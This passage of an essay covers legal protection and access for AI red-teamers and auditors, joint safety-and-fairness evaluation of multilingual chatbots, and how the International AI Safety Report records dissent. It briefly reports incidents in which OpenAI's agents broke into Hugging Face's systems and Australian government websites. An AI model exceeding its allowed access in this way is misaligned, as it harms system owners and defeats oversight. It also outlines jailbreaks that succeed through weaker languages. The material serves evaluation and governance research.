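A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies for two such promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone suspended unfairly.

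The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the testing that had exposed flaws in their systems. Under American law, a company could try to sue a tester for exceeding authorised access to a computer, or for bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues cited no lawsuit against an AI tester, but they reported account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of one of the 23 authors, the artist Reid Southen, after he showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material.

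Some companies already protected people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. But Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that companies give up this discretion. A researcher who broke the reporting rules would still lose the protection, and a court could examine what the researcher had done. The safe harbour would cover only civil claims by the company, so someone who made an image generator produce illegal pictures might still face prosecution, a risk that only a government can remove.

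The paper gives the six only limited evidence that legal threats prevent useful testing. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, in which researchers reported choosing milder attacks to study and sharing dangerous findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out the people whom the threats had stopped altogether. The survey and interviews the six were considering would fill that gap.

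The proposal by Longpre and colleagues suits both communities because they use "safety research" for any attempt to produce behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, which covers hate speech as well as help with weapons. They don't discuss which is worse. Longpre's co-authors also come from different fields. Alexander Robey, Patrick Chao and Zheng-Xin Yong had published on ways around models' safeguards, while Borhane Blili-Hamelin had co-written a report for the research institute Data & Society on using red-teaming to hold AI developers accountable.

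This makes the paper a cross-community project if work on bypassing safeguards counts as AI safety. The case is weaker if the safety side must include someone known for work on the risk of losing control of AI. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell fit that description better, but they gave feedback and are not co-authors.

An open letter with the same request accompanied the paper in March 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. Blili-Hamelin's own organisation, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), supported the letter because it hoped voluntary reporting schemes would teach companies to turn reports of harm into real changes, and so lead to deeper structural reform. Companies would be unlikely to share this reason, which ARVA took from a report on bug bounties by Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic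 Justice League. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary by some of the paper's authors, instead emphasises flaws in models that already have millions of users. Supporters could sign without choosing between these reasons, as in Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements.

### The case for deeper access

Besides protection, Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit is supposed to provide a high level of scrutiny. They also wanted the auditor's access to be disclosed for every audit. Without that disclosure, the public may mistake a few weeks of queries for a full inspection.

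A company can object that an auditor might leak the model. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The auditor sends programs to the company's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. The auditor can first develop these programs on a mock version. The company still has to watch what it returns, because some combinations of internal values would let someone reconstruct the model.
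- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear sites in person.
- **Legal.** The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and accepts rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They argue that with these measures, an auditor need not be a greater risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. The comparison is persuasive for a small number of well-vetted auditors, but less so for hundreds of independent testers, whom no company could host or vet in the same way.

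The paper appeared at the ethics conference FAccT, but its authors came mostly from technical AI safety, law and policy. Casper and Carson Ezell were the central writers. Three other authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave general feedback. The paper draws heavily on ethics research, including studies by Buolamwini, Birhane and Deborah Raji, none of whom is an author.

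The paper is therefore closer to safety researchers' work at an ethics venue than to a joint project. The distinction is not sharp, because two of its authors, Alan Chan and David Krueger, had already co-written a 2023 FAccT paper with Shalaleh Rismani and others about harms from AI systems that act on their own. Counting papers by venue can also mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their ethics collection from the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, so this paper would count there as AI ethics.

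### Reporting what a tester finds

A tester with legal protection and good access still has to decide whom to tell about a flaw. The 2024 safe harbour paper noted that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish the harmful prompts at all, and that companies varied greatly in how likely they were to reply. It recommended a practice from computer security, in which a researcher reports a flaw promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre led a further paper on third-party flaw disclosure in 2025.

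This arrangement works best when one company can fix the flaw. If an attack works on several companies' models, a tester who tells only one company leaves the others' users exposed. A shared reporting channel would help, and it could also carry reports of discrimination.

Security and ethics groups had already asked separately for similar rules. The Hacking Policy Council wanted the norms for reporting security flaws, including time to fix a problem before publication, to eventually cover reports of misaligned AI. The Algorithmic Justice League wanted schemes for disclosing algorithmic harms, and it wanted audits to involve the people affected. A joint reporting system could therefore attract support from both groups.

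### Auditing whole companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) moved from testing models to examining the companies that build the most advanced ones. They want auditors to have deep but secure access to confidential information, including meeting notes and decision logs. Auditors can learn things from such records that they can't learn from the model, such as whether managers knew about a danger before releasing a product. An ethics auditor could use the same records to find out who approved a hiring tool after a test showed it disadvantaged older applicants.

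The long author list includes people from AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing where Miles Brundage works, and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and METR, which measures what advanced models can do. Others come from universities, an insurance company and the certification company UL Solutions. No author is listed with an organisation that specialises in the social harms of AI, such as DAIR or the AI Now Institute. University researchers can still have a record in AI ethics, so affiliations alone don't rule out a cross-community project. But the paper's declared subject is "safety and security practices", and its lead authors work mainly on the governance of advanced AI, so it looks like a broad project led by safety researchers.

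Authorship is also weaker evidence of agreement here than usual. The paper includes a notice that, except for Brundage, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim. This let many people contribute to a wide-ranging text without approving all of it, but a legislator who sees METR or Yale on the first page can't tell which recommendations the author from that institution supports. The six could avoid this problem by listing which members back each recommendation.

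### What changed afterwards

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in response to an early draft of their proposal. This is the clearest evidence of the proposal's influence. The account is the researchers', not OpenAI's, but anyone can check the new wording. Some ambiguity remained about which activities OpenAI would protect.

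OpenAI made this change before the open letter appeared, so the 350 signatures can't have caused it. Sending a company a draft seems to have achieved more in this case than the public campaign had by the summer. That is encouraging for a small group like the six, though one company's response doesn't show that the method usually works. Cohere also allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks, but without an explicit legal promise. Neither the paper nor the authors' summary attributes Cohere's policy to the proposal.

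The public campaign had less visible effect at first. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, few of them had kept the promise. People who had written the letter then took the request to policymakers in the brief for Stanford HAI. They argued that researchers who test AI for safety and trustworthiness lacked the protections that companies and the Department of Justice already gave ordinary security researchers.

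There is little sign that the arguments for deeper access changed general practice either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies becoming less open about their data and models as competition increases, and external researchers still often being limited to queries. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most had no external, independent auditor. More than 66% of these audits were only concepts or proposals, so the finding partly reflects how young this research is.

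In autumn 2026 AI companies promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. This resembles the secure on-site access that Casper and colleagues recommended in 2024, but there is a more immediate explanation for the promise. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* attributes recent calls for independent oversight to lawsuits over chatbots and to incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and Australian government websites. The 2024 paper may have made the idea familiar, but its earlier date doesn't show that it did.

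The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why the terms of such a promise matter. According to the same paper, three researchers conducted the only outside inquiry, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access that most auditors never get, but the team's size and the short visit limited how many records they could read. An embedded evaluator could stay longer, but this would help only if the company let them choose what to examine.

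It is similarly hard to tell whether the papers influenced two state measures: California's AB 1405, which concerns a register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315, which concerns a duty to undergo audits. An audit duty would address Casper and colleagues' complaint that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. A register resembles the American system for financial auditors, which they cite as a precedent. Legislators could have borrowed from finance without reading any paper on AI, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a committee analysis that cites one of the papers, a clause that repeats a paper's wording, or testimony from the person who drafted the bill.

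### Who chooses the auditors

When companies choose their own auditors, they can favour people who share their views. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. At the time of the British AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and about a dozen other civil society groups argued that companies should not judge their own work.

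A safe harbour partly avoids the choice of who qualifies, because it protects anyone who follows the rules. For access that needs approval, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits make that choice. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues warn that this approach fails if a company picks only a few partners or excludes its critics.

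A company can't show its meeting notes to everyone, so deeper access means someone has to choose the auditors. Technical safety organisations are likely to have an advantage because they already test models for developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work for organisations that could carry out the audits it recommends. That is a reason to let someone else choose, though it doesn't make the paper's proposals wrong. A public body could appoint auditors from both communities and pay them from a fee on the companies. The companies would then have to trust auditors they had not picked, and might give them the least access the law allowed.

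### What auditors may publish

Safety auditors often have a good reason to withhold details, since a working attack is dangerous until the developer has blocked it, but evidence of discrimination usually gives an attacker nothing to use. If a system rejects qualified applicants from one neighbourhood, secrecy protects the company while the system keeps rejecting them. A developer may also need much longer than 90 days to correct a bias, because it may have to collect new data and retrain the model.

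For the medical chatbot, the six considered a rule of issuing an immediate warning but withholding the exact wording. That rule would therefore also work for cases of discrimination. A tester could publish right away that a problem exists, how large it is and whom it affects.

Auditors inside a company face a stricter limit because they have normally signed a confidentiality agreement. According to Raji and colleagues, algorithmic audits tend to fall short on publicly disclosing their methods and results, among other things. At a minimum, auditors could publish what access they requested, what they received and whether the company changed the report. Readers could then tell whether a clean result came from a full inspection or a restricted one, and the company would not have to reveal trade secrets.

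### Bias and labour harms

The safe harbour proposal covers any flaw in a system, including bias. A 2024 petition sought an exemption from American copyright law so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI, which suggests that fairness auditors face some of the same legal obstacles as people who test safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* suits fairness audits less well because it focuses on a few leading companies, which leaves out simple systems such as the welfare algorithm in the licensing example. By contrast, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits because of what a system is used for, regardless of how advanced it is.

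The two communities may therefore want different laws even when both ask for "audits". Safety researchers would gain most from deep inspections of a few developers, while ethics researchers would gain most from simpler inspections of many organisations that use AI. The six don't have to choose between these in a bill that protects testers, but they would in a bill that paid for inspections.

Harm to workers is harder to include. The outside-the-box information that Casper and colleagues describe would help an auditor study how human raters influenced a model, but it does not include the raters' pay or working conditions. An auditor who wants to know how a contractor treats the people who label violent images needs payroll records and private interviews with those workers. If the ethics members want this in the bill, they will have to ask for a separate right to inspect contractors, because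 protecting people who test a model does not give auditors access to a contractor's records.

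## Designing an evaluation that answers both communities' questions

An auditor who has access to an AI system still has to decide what to test. Separate tests for danger and for unfairness could answer each community's question, but they would miss problems that link the two, such as a safeguard that blocks attacks in one language by refusing most of its speakers' requests. A joint evaluation can follow six steps:

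1. Name the harm and the people who would suffer it.
2. Choose what to measure.
3. Check that the test measures that harm (its construct validity).
4. Set the pass criteria in advance, for the average and for each affected group.
5. Repeat the tests after any fix, and look for side effects.
6. Publish the limits along with the results.

The harm comes first because a team that starts with a convenient benchmark will tend to define the harm as whatever the benchmark counts.

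### Naming the harm and who suffers it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the agenda's five problems with real failures. Both were at the AI Now Institute, so their paper is a critique from the ethics side rather than a cross-community project. Still, they took the safety categories seriously and asked what each one explained.

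In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Safety researchers call this problem absent supervision. Uber's managers could have addressed it by checking afterwards how operators had behaved, but they rarely did. Federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a white truck that its software could not distinguish from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot, but he had come to rely on it and did not react. A test of the override would have shown only that it worked, so an evaluator would have had to observe the people who were supposed to supervise the cars to detect either problem.

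Raji and Dobbe also found harms that don't fit the 2016 definition of an accident. Subscribers sued Netflix because its competition to improve recommendations exposed their private viewing records. The company gained better recommendations while the subscribers bore the risk, so the designer's intentions are a poor guide to whether anything went wrong. Other harms, such as the mistreatment of people who label training data, occur before a model does anything.

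Safety researchers had asked whether a system did what its designer wanted. The paper widened that question to include whom the system and the company around it harmed. Its evidence is limited. Raji and Dobbe picked a few cases to match the categories, so the cases can't show how often failures are organisational. None of them involved a system that pursued a goal against its operators' wishes.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, took that second concern to the ethics conference FAccT. Ethics researchers often object that calling software an "agent" shifts the blame from its makers to the machine. Chan and colleagues did not try to settle what is and isn't an agent. They listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

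- **Underspecification.** The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact.** Its actions affect the world without a human stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness.** It behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning.** It makes decisions that depend on one another over time.

A system that can write a literature review given only the topic is more agentic than a search engine, which leaves its user to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. Chan and colleagues don't consider a factory robot an agent, even if it runs for weeks without an operator, because it only carries out a fixed task.

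Separating agency from responsibility answered the objection about blame. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and a company can likewise be responsible for a system it doesn't fully control. This distinction let ethics researchers discuss loss of control as a problem of accountability. It also challenged the view, found in earlier work on accountability, that designers control how their software behaves.

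The paper also changed the safety side's account of who would lose control. People in general might lose power to AI systems, but they might also lose it to a "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors. Some harms would build up slowly from decisions that seem minor. For example, a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise housing costs across the United States. Chan and colleagues discuss these harms alongside standard safety examples, such as a system that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this scored more points than finishing the race.

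They also replied to the 2022 argument by Deborah Raji and others that deployed AI often doesn't work. They agreed that these failures were a reason not to deploy more agentic systems, but expected hype and investment to lead to deployment anyway. If they are right, evaluators should expect systems that are both faulty and hard to control.

The paper probably counts as a cross-community project. Its 22 authors include David Krueger and a researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Two safety funders, Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, supported individual authors. Shalaleh Rismani, who later worked with Bo and colleagues, is also an author, though not among those credited with most of the writing. Other authors may have done AI ethics work that their affiliations don't show.

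There is little evidence that either paper changed how people test systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites Raji and Dobbe. These citations show only that later researchers knew of the two earlier papers.

### Checking that the test measures the harm

Construct validity often fails because the harm is hard to observe and testers measure something easier. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool that recommended cancer treatments. Privacy laws made patients' records unavailable, so the tool drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to use. A new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer after a study that included only four lung cancer patients, but the tool's recommendations stayed the same. A test of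 whether its advice matched the published literature would not have measured whether it helped patients. Raji and Dobbe present this as a case of scalable oversight, one of the five problems from 2016, but an ethics researcher could equally call it a failure of construct validity.

Government AI safety institutes had similar trouble in a joint test of chatbots in ten languages, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore's institute led the test, joined by institutes or offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around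 a model's safeguards. AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, supplied 400 of the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators checked its judgements.

The annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. But testers who assume that English is the safe baseline would overlook that it did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

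Some of the prompts did not test what they were supposed to. One Cantonese prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian annotators judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so helping with the copying would not have been wrong. The Cantonese test also left out violent crime and jailbreaks, so its fairly good results can't be compared with those for languages tested on the full set.

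Some answers were also hard to label. When asked in Telugu about a person's biological parents, one model produced incomprehensible text about film stars and then switched to English. This response reveals no private information, but it doesn't show that the model protects privacy in Telugu, since a more fluent version might answer the question. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for such edge cases. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a much smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B. Its copyright prompts turned out to measure the model's ability in each language rather than its safety, so the final figures exclude them.

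The automated judge was another source of error. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In most of these disagreements, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. If a judge is wrong about 15% of answers, testers can't rely on it to tell whether a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time.

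Finally, the institutes called a refusal "overly cautious" if it gave no reasons or alternatives. That measures whether a refusal is helpful, but not whether the model should have refused. A model could refuse a harmless medical question, explain why at length, and not be counted as overly cautious. Counting refusals also takes care, because models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. Searching for phrases like "I can't help" would miss many refusals.

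The exercise addressed both a safety question, whether safeguards work, and an ethics question, whether they work equally well for speakers of different languages. But the institutes list contributors by name and not by field, so it is unclear whether people from both communities took part.

### An invented example in two languages

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the six researchers test a company's chatbot, which receives 95% of its requests in English and 5% in a second language. When users make harmful requests, the chatbot complies 2% of the time in English and 15% of the time in the second language. The company's rule is that no more than 3% of harmful requests may succeed on average. If harmful requests are split between the languages in the same way as other traffic, the average is:

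0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.90% + 0.75% = 2.65%

The chatbot passes, although its failure rate in the second language is five times the ceiling. It would still pass if 22% of harmful requests in that language succeeded. Because the average weights each language by its share of traffic, the same chatbot would fail, with no change to its safeguards, if the second language grew from 5% to 8% of traffic.

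The company then makes its filter stricter in the second language. This cuts the success rate of harmful requests there from 15% to 3%, but raises the share of harmless requests that the chatbot wrongly refuses from 4% to 20%. Suppose wrongful refusals in English stay at 4%.

| | English | Second language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed, before the fix | 2% | 15% | 2.65% |
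| Harmful requests that succeed, after the fix | 2% | 3% | 2.05% |
| Harmless requests refused, before the fix | 4% | 4% | 4.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, after the fix | 4% | 20% | 4.8% |

A safety team that reported only the average success rate of attacks would miss the weak safeguard. If it tested each language separately, it would find the weakness and approve the fix, but miss the refusals. A fairness team that compared only refusal rates for ordinary users would see 4% in both languages before the fix and conclude that the chatbot treats speakers of both equally. After the fix, it would find the 20% refusal rate and might ask the company to remove the filter, without knowing that this would let 15% of attacks succeed again. Each mistake follows from measuring only one kind of error, though real teams are often more thorough.

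Safety researchers have their own reason to look beyond the average. Translated requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards showed that an attacker can choose the weaker language. That attacker succeeds 15% of the time, however few ordinary users write in it.

The trade-off is also hard to see from percentages alone. Suppose the chatbot receives a million harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones each week. In the second language, the fix reduces successful harmful requests from 75 to 15 and raises wrongful refusals from 2,000 to 10,000. It prevents 60 harmful answers but adds 8,000 wrongful refusals, or about 133 for each harmful answer prevented. The six could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to keep the filter, because the trade may be good if the harmful answers explain how to make a weapon, but terrible if they are rude jokes and the refused users were asking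 about medicines.

Evaluators who use existing tests may miss both problems. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) combines safety, over-refusal and conversational material, and notes that the earlier multilingual studies it reviews do not cover all three together.

### A joint rule and its difficulties

A joint rule could require this chatbot, in every language, to comply with at most 3% of harmful requests and refuse at most 5% of harmless ones. The original version fails the first condition and the fixed version fails the second. The company would have to look for a better remedy, such as retraining the safeguard on examples by native speakers, and then repeat both tests in both languages. This resembles the joint benchmark that Roytburg and Miller proposed, but they did not say what the limits should be, and the choice can't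 be purely technical. People who speak the second language should help set the limits, because they are affected by the refusals and may also be the victims of the harmful answers.

The rule uses ceilings because, if it only required equal results, the company could comply by weakening the English safeguard until 15% of attacks succeeded in English too. A limit on the gap between languages can supplement the ceilings but shouldn't replace them.

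Testing each group also takes more data. If the six drew 1,000 harmful prompts in proportion to traffic, only 50 would be in the second language. They should test the same number in each language and apply the traffic shares only when they calculate the average. Even 300 prompts might not be enough. If nine of them succeeded, the measured rate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%. But 99 prompts with no successes would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 3%.

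In the small Llama test, none of the 75 English prompts produced an unsafe answer, compared with 35 of the 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the automatic translation and labelling were reliable, this is good evidence that the model is less safe in those five languages as a group than in English. But the true rate of unsafe answers in English could still be almost 4%. Each of the five other languages produced between five and eight unsafe answers, and those differences are too small to show which language is the least safe.

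A company might also object that some group will always fail by chance. Ten languages and five kinds of harm give 50 results. If a safe model had an independent 5% chance of failing each one, it would fail at least one 92% of the time. The six could retest any failed combination with new prompts and count only a second failure. They should agree on this rule before they see any results, because otherwise the company will ask for retests only when they would help it.

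A harder objection is that the rule might lead companies to drop small languages. Withdrawing the chatbot from the second language would satisfy both ceilings but leave that language's speakers without it. The rule could count withdrawal as a refusal of every request, which would make withdrawal the worst possible result. But if the chatbot gives dangerous instructions and the company has no better fix, a temporary withdrawal may still be right, and the safety and ethics members might disagree about when it is.

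### Who designs the test and what they publish

People can take part in an evaluation without having much say in it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in three joint tests by the government institutes. In the multilingual test, the institutes discussed the harm categories together, but Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages and wrote the annotation guide. Kenya's institute annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In a later test of AI agents, it created tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. This brought regional risks into the evaluation, but another institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools.

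Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They point out that in the test of agents, the automated judge was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little or no control over the scoring tools. They don't claim that one caused the other. The pattern was less clear in the multilingual test, where the judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, the language of a wealthy member that ran its own tests, and Kiswahili was among the four languages with a discrepancy of 5% or less. Still, someone who speaks the language is more likely to notice a bad prompt or a misjudged answer, and can correct it only if the rules allow it.

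An evaluation should publish its limits so that readers can judge how far to trust each result. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single run in each language, that most languages had few annotators, and that two models can't represent the whole industry. They also released their datasets so others can repeat the test, but their results identify the models only as "Model A" and "Model B". This suits an exercise meant mainly to improve testing methods. It is much less useful to a Kiswahili speaker choosing between the models, because the models' results in that language differed by up to 31 percentage points.

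For the invented chatbot, the six would name the product and its version, and publish both error rates for each language with the number of prompts each rate is based on. They would also state what they hadn't tested, such as long conversations, other dialects of the second language, and whether people who receive a wrongful refusal try again or give up. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper saying that evaluations can measure what a model does but "cannot measure its impact on human perception and behavior". The six would have to talk to patients to find out how a refusal affects a patient who asked about a medicine.

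## Writing a joint report that records disagreement

After testing the chatbot, the six researchers have to report what they found, even though they still disagree about whether the stricter filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Researchers have two established ways to write together without settling such a dispute. In a synthesis, many authors accurately describe the existing evidence and where experts interpret it differently, but they don't have to narrow the disagreement. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to narrow it by designing a study together and agreeing in advance how to test their disagreement.

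### Roles and dissent in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is the main synthesis with contributors from both communities. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit agreed to support it, and an interim version was published as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Both focus on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, so they contain little about simple systems such as the welfare algorithm.

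Deborah Raji helped write the first edition, alongside Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in the Global South, and the safety researcher Mantas Mazeika. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, who has worked on fairness in machine learning, and Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of AI.

The report credits 96 experts in different roles. Thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated 33 of them to an advisory panel, and another 32 were senior advisers. The other 31 led or wrote the report, and the writers collectively had full discretion over its content. Narayanan and Russell are credited as advisers, which doesn't mean that either approved the chapter on loss of control.

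Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review process in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that the government-nominated panel gave only technical feedback. The report also recommends no policies, so its contributors don't have to settle the question most likely to divide them.

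No one involved had to agree with the final report. According to a notice in the first edition, the text doesn't represent the views of the Chair or of any particular writer or adviser. The contributors write that they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major", and they record their dissent as a range of opinion. For example, according to the report, some experts consider it implausible that people could lose control of AI within several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe.

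This describes the dispute fairly, but it leaves out how many experts hold each view and whether Raji and Russell are on different sides. Without the numbers, a legislator can't tell whether the experts were evenly split or only one objected.

### Whether the report neglects bias

Roytburg and Miller cite the first edition as an example of reports that focus on technical control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness. Section lengths in the first and second editions provide a rough check on this criticism.

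| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | 5 | No section |
| Market concentration | 5 | No section |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | No section | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 9 | 7 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |

The charge is wrong about the edition that Roytburg and Miller cite. In that edition, bias gets almost as much space as loss of control, and the environment gets more. The summary of findings also lists biased output among the harms already well established.

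The bias chapter is substantial and traces bias from data collection through labelling to deployment. It also points out gaps in ethics research, noting, for example, that papers at FAccT in 2023 were twice as likely to address race and gender as age. It includes results that don't fit a simple pattern. Models that screen CVs have often favoured white women's names over Black women's, but in some cases Black or Hispanic men fared worst.

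The chapter also records a dispute among fairness researchers. According to an "impossibility theorem", a system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. In an invented example, a bank's software flags loan applicants it expects to default. Of 100 applicants in each of two groups, 50 would default in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, the software catches 80% of future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 applicants who would repay in the first group, and only 4 of the 80 in the second.

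In the first group, the software flags 50 people. Ten of them would have repaid, so it wrongly flags 20% of the group's 50 reliable applicants. In the second group, it flags 20 people. Four of them would have repaid, so it wrongly flags 5% of the group's 80 reliable applicants. The software treats the groups equally by two standards, but by a third, it wrongly flags reliable applicants in the first group at four times the rate in the second.

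The report sets this theorem beside research suggesting that a system can meet several fairness criteria to a significant extent, and calls the feasibility of complete fairness "debated". The two findings are compatible, because the theorem rules out complete fairness and the other research concerns how close a system can get to it. A synthesis can make researchers seem to disagree when they are answering different questions.

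### What the second edition left out

The charge of neglect fits the 2026 edition much better. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They state in a footnote that this excludes subjects the first edition covered, such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They made the change after consultation, partly to complement a new United Nations panel on AI. The new scope still covers more than catastrophic risks, since they kept the labour market and added human autonomy.

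Raji and Okolo no longer contribute, but neither does Mazeika, so the departures were not all from the ethics side. Narayanan and Russell remained senior advisers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has published in both fields, joined the writing group, and Shalaleh Rismani became a core writer. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, had worked with Swoboda on the analysis of the distraction argument. The section on bias disappeared even though the group still included people who could have written it. Ethics researchers who join a synthesis should therefore ask who will decide the scope of the next edition.

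The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has since taken up some of the missing subjects. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) has sections on human rights and democracy, and on security and environmental effects. Dividing the work keeps two large groups from reviewing the same studies. It also means that the safety report no longer has to cover how a safeguard against a frontier risk affects bias, the kind of side effect that the six found in their chatbot. The UN panel could study such conflicts, since its remit includes both security and human rights.

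### The steps of an adversarial collaboration

Psychologists developed adversarial collaboration for disputes that had produced years of replies. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) applied it to a famous puzzle. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described to people a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

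The error also appeared when the researchers asked how many women like Linda fitted each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording was the cause, because "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean both groups added together, as "friends and colleagues" does in "She invited friends and colleagues to the party". He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would vanish. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

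Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Each group saw only one of the descriptions below, though some experiments also included unrelated "filler" categories such as high school teachers. A significantly higher average estimate for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers shows the error.

| Experiment | Filler categories | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers, "and" | Feminist bank tellers, "and are" |
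|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

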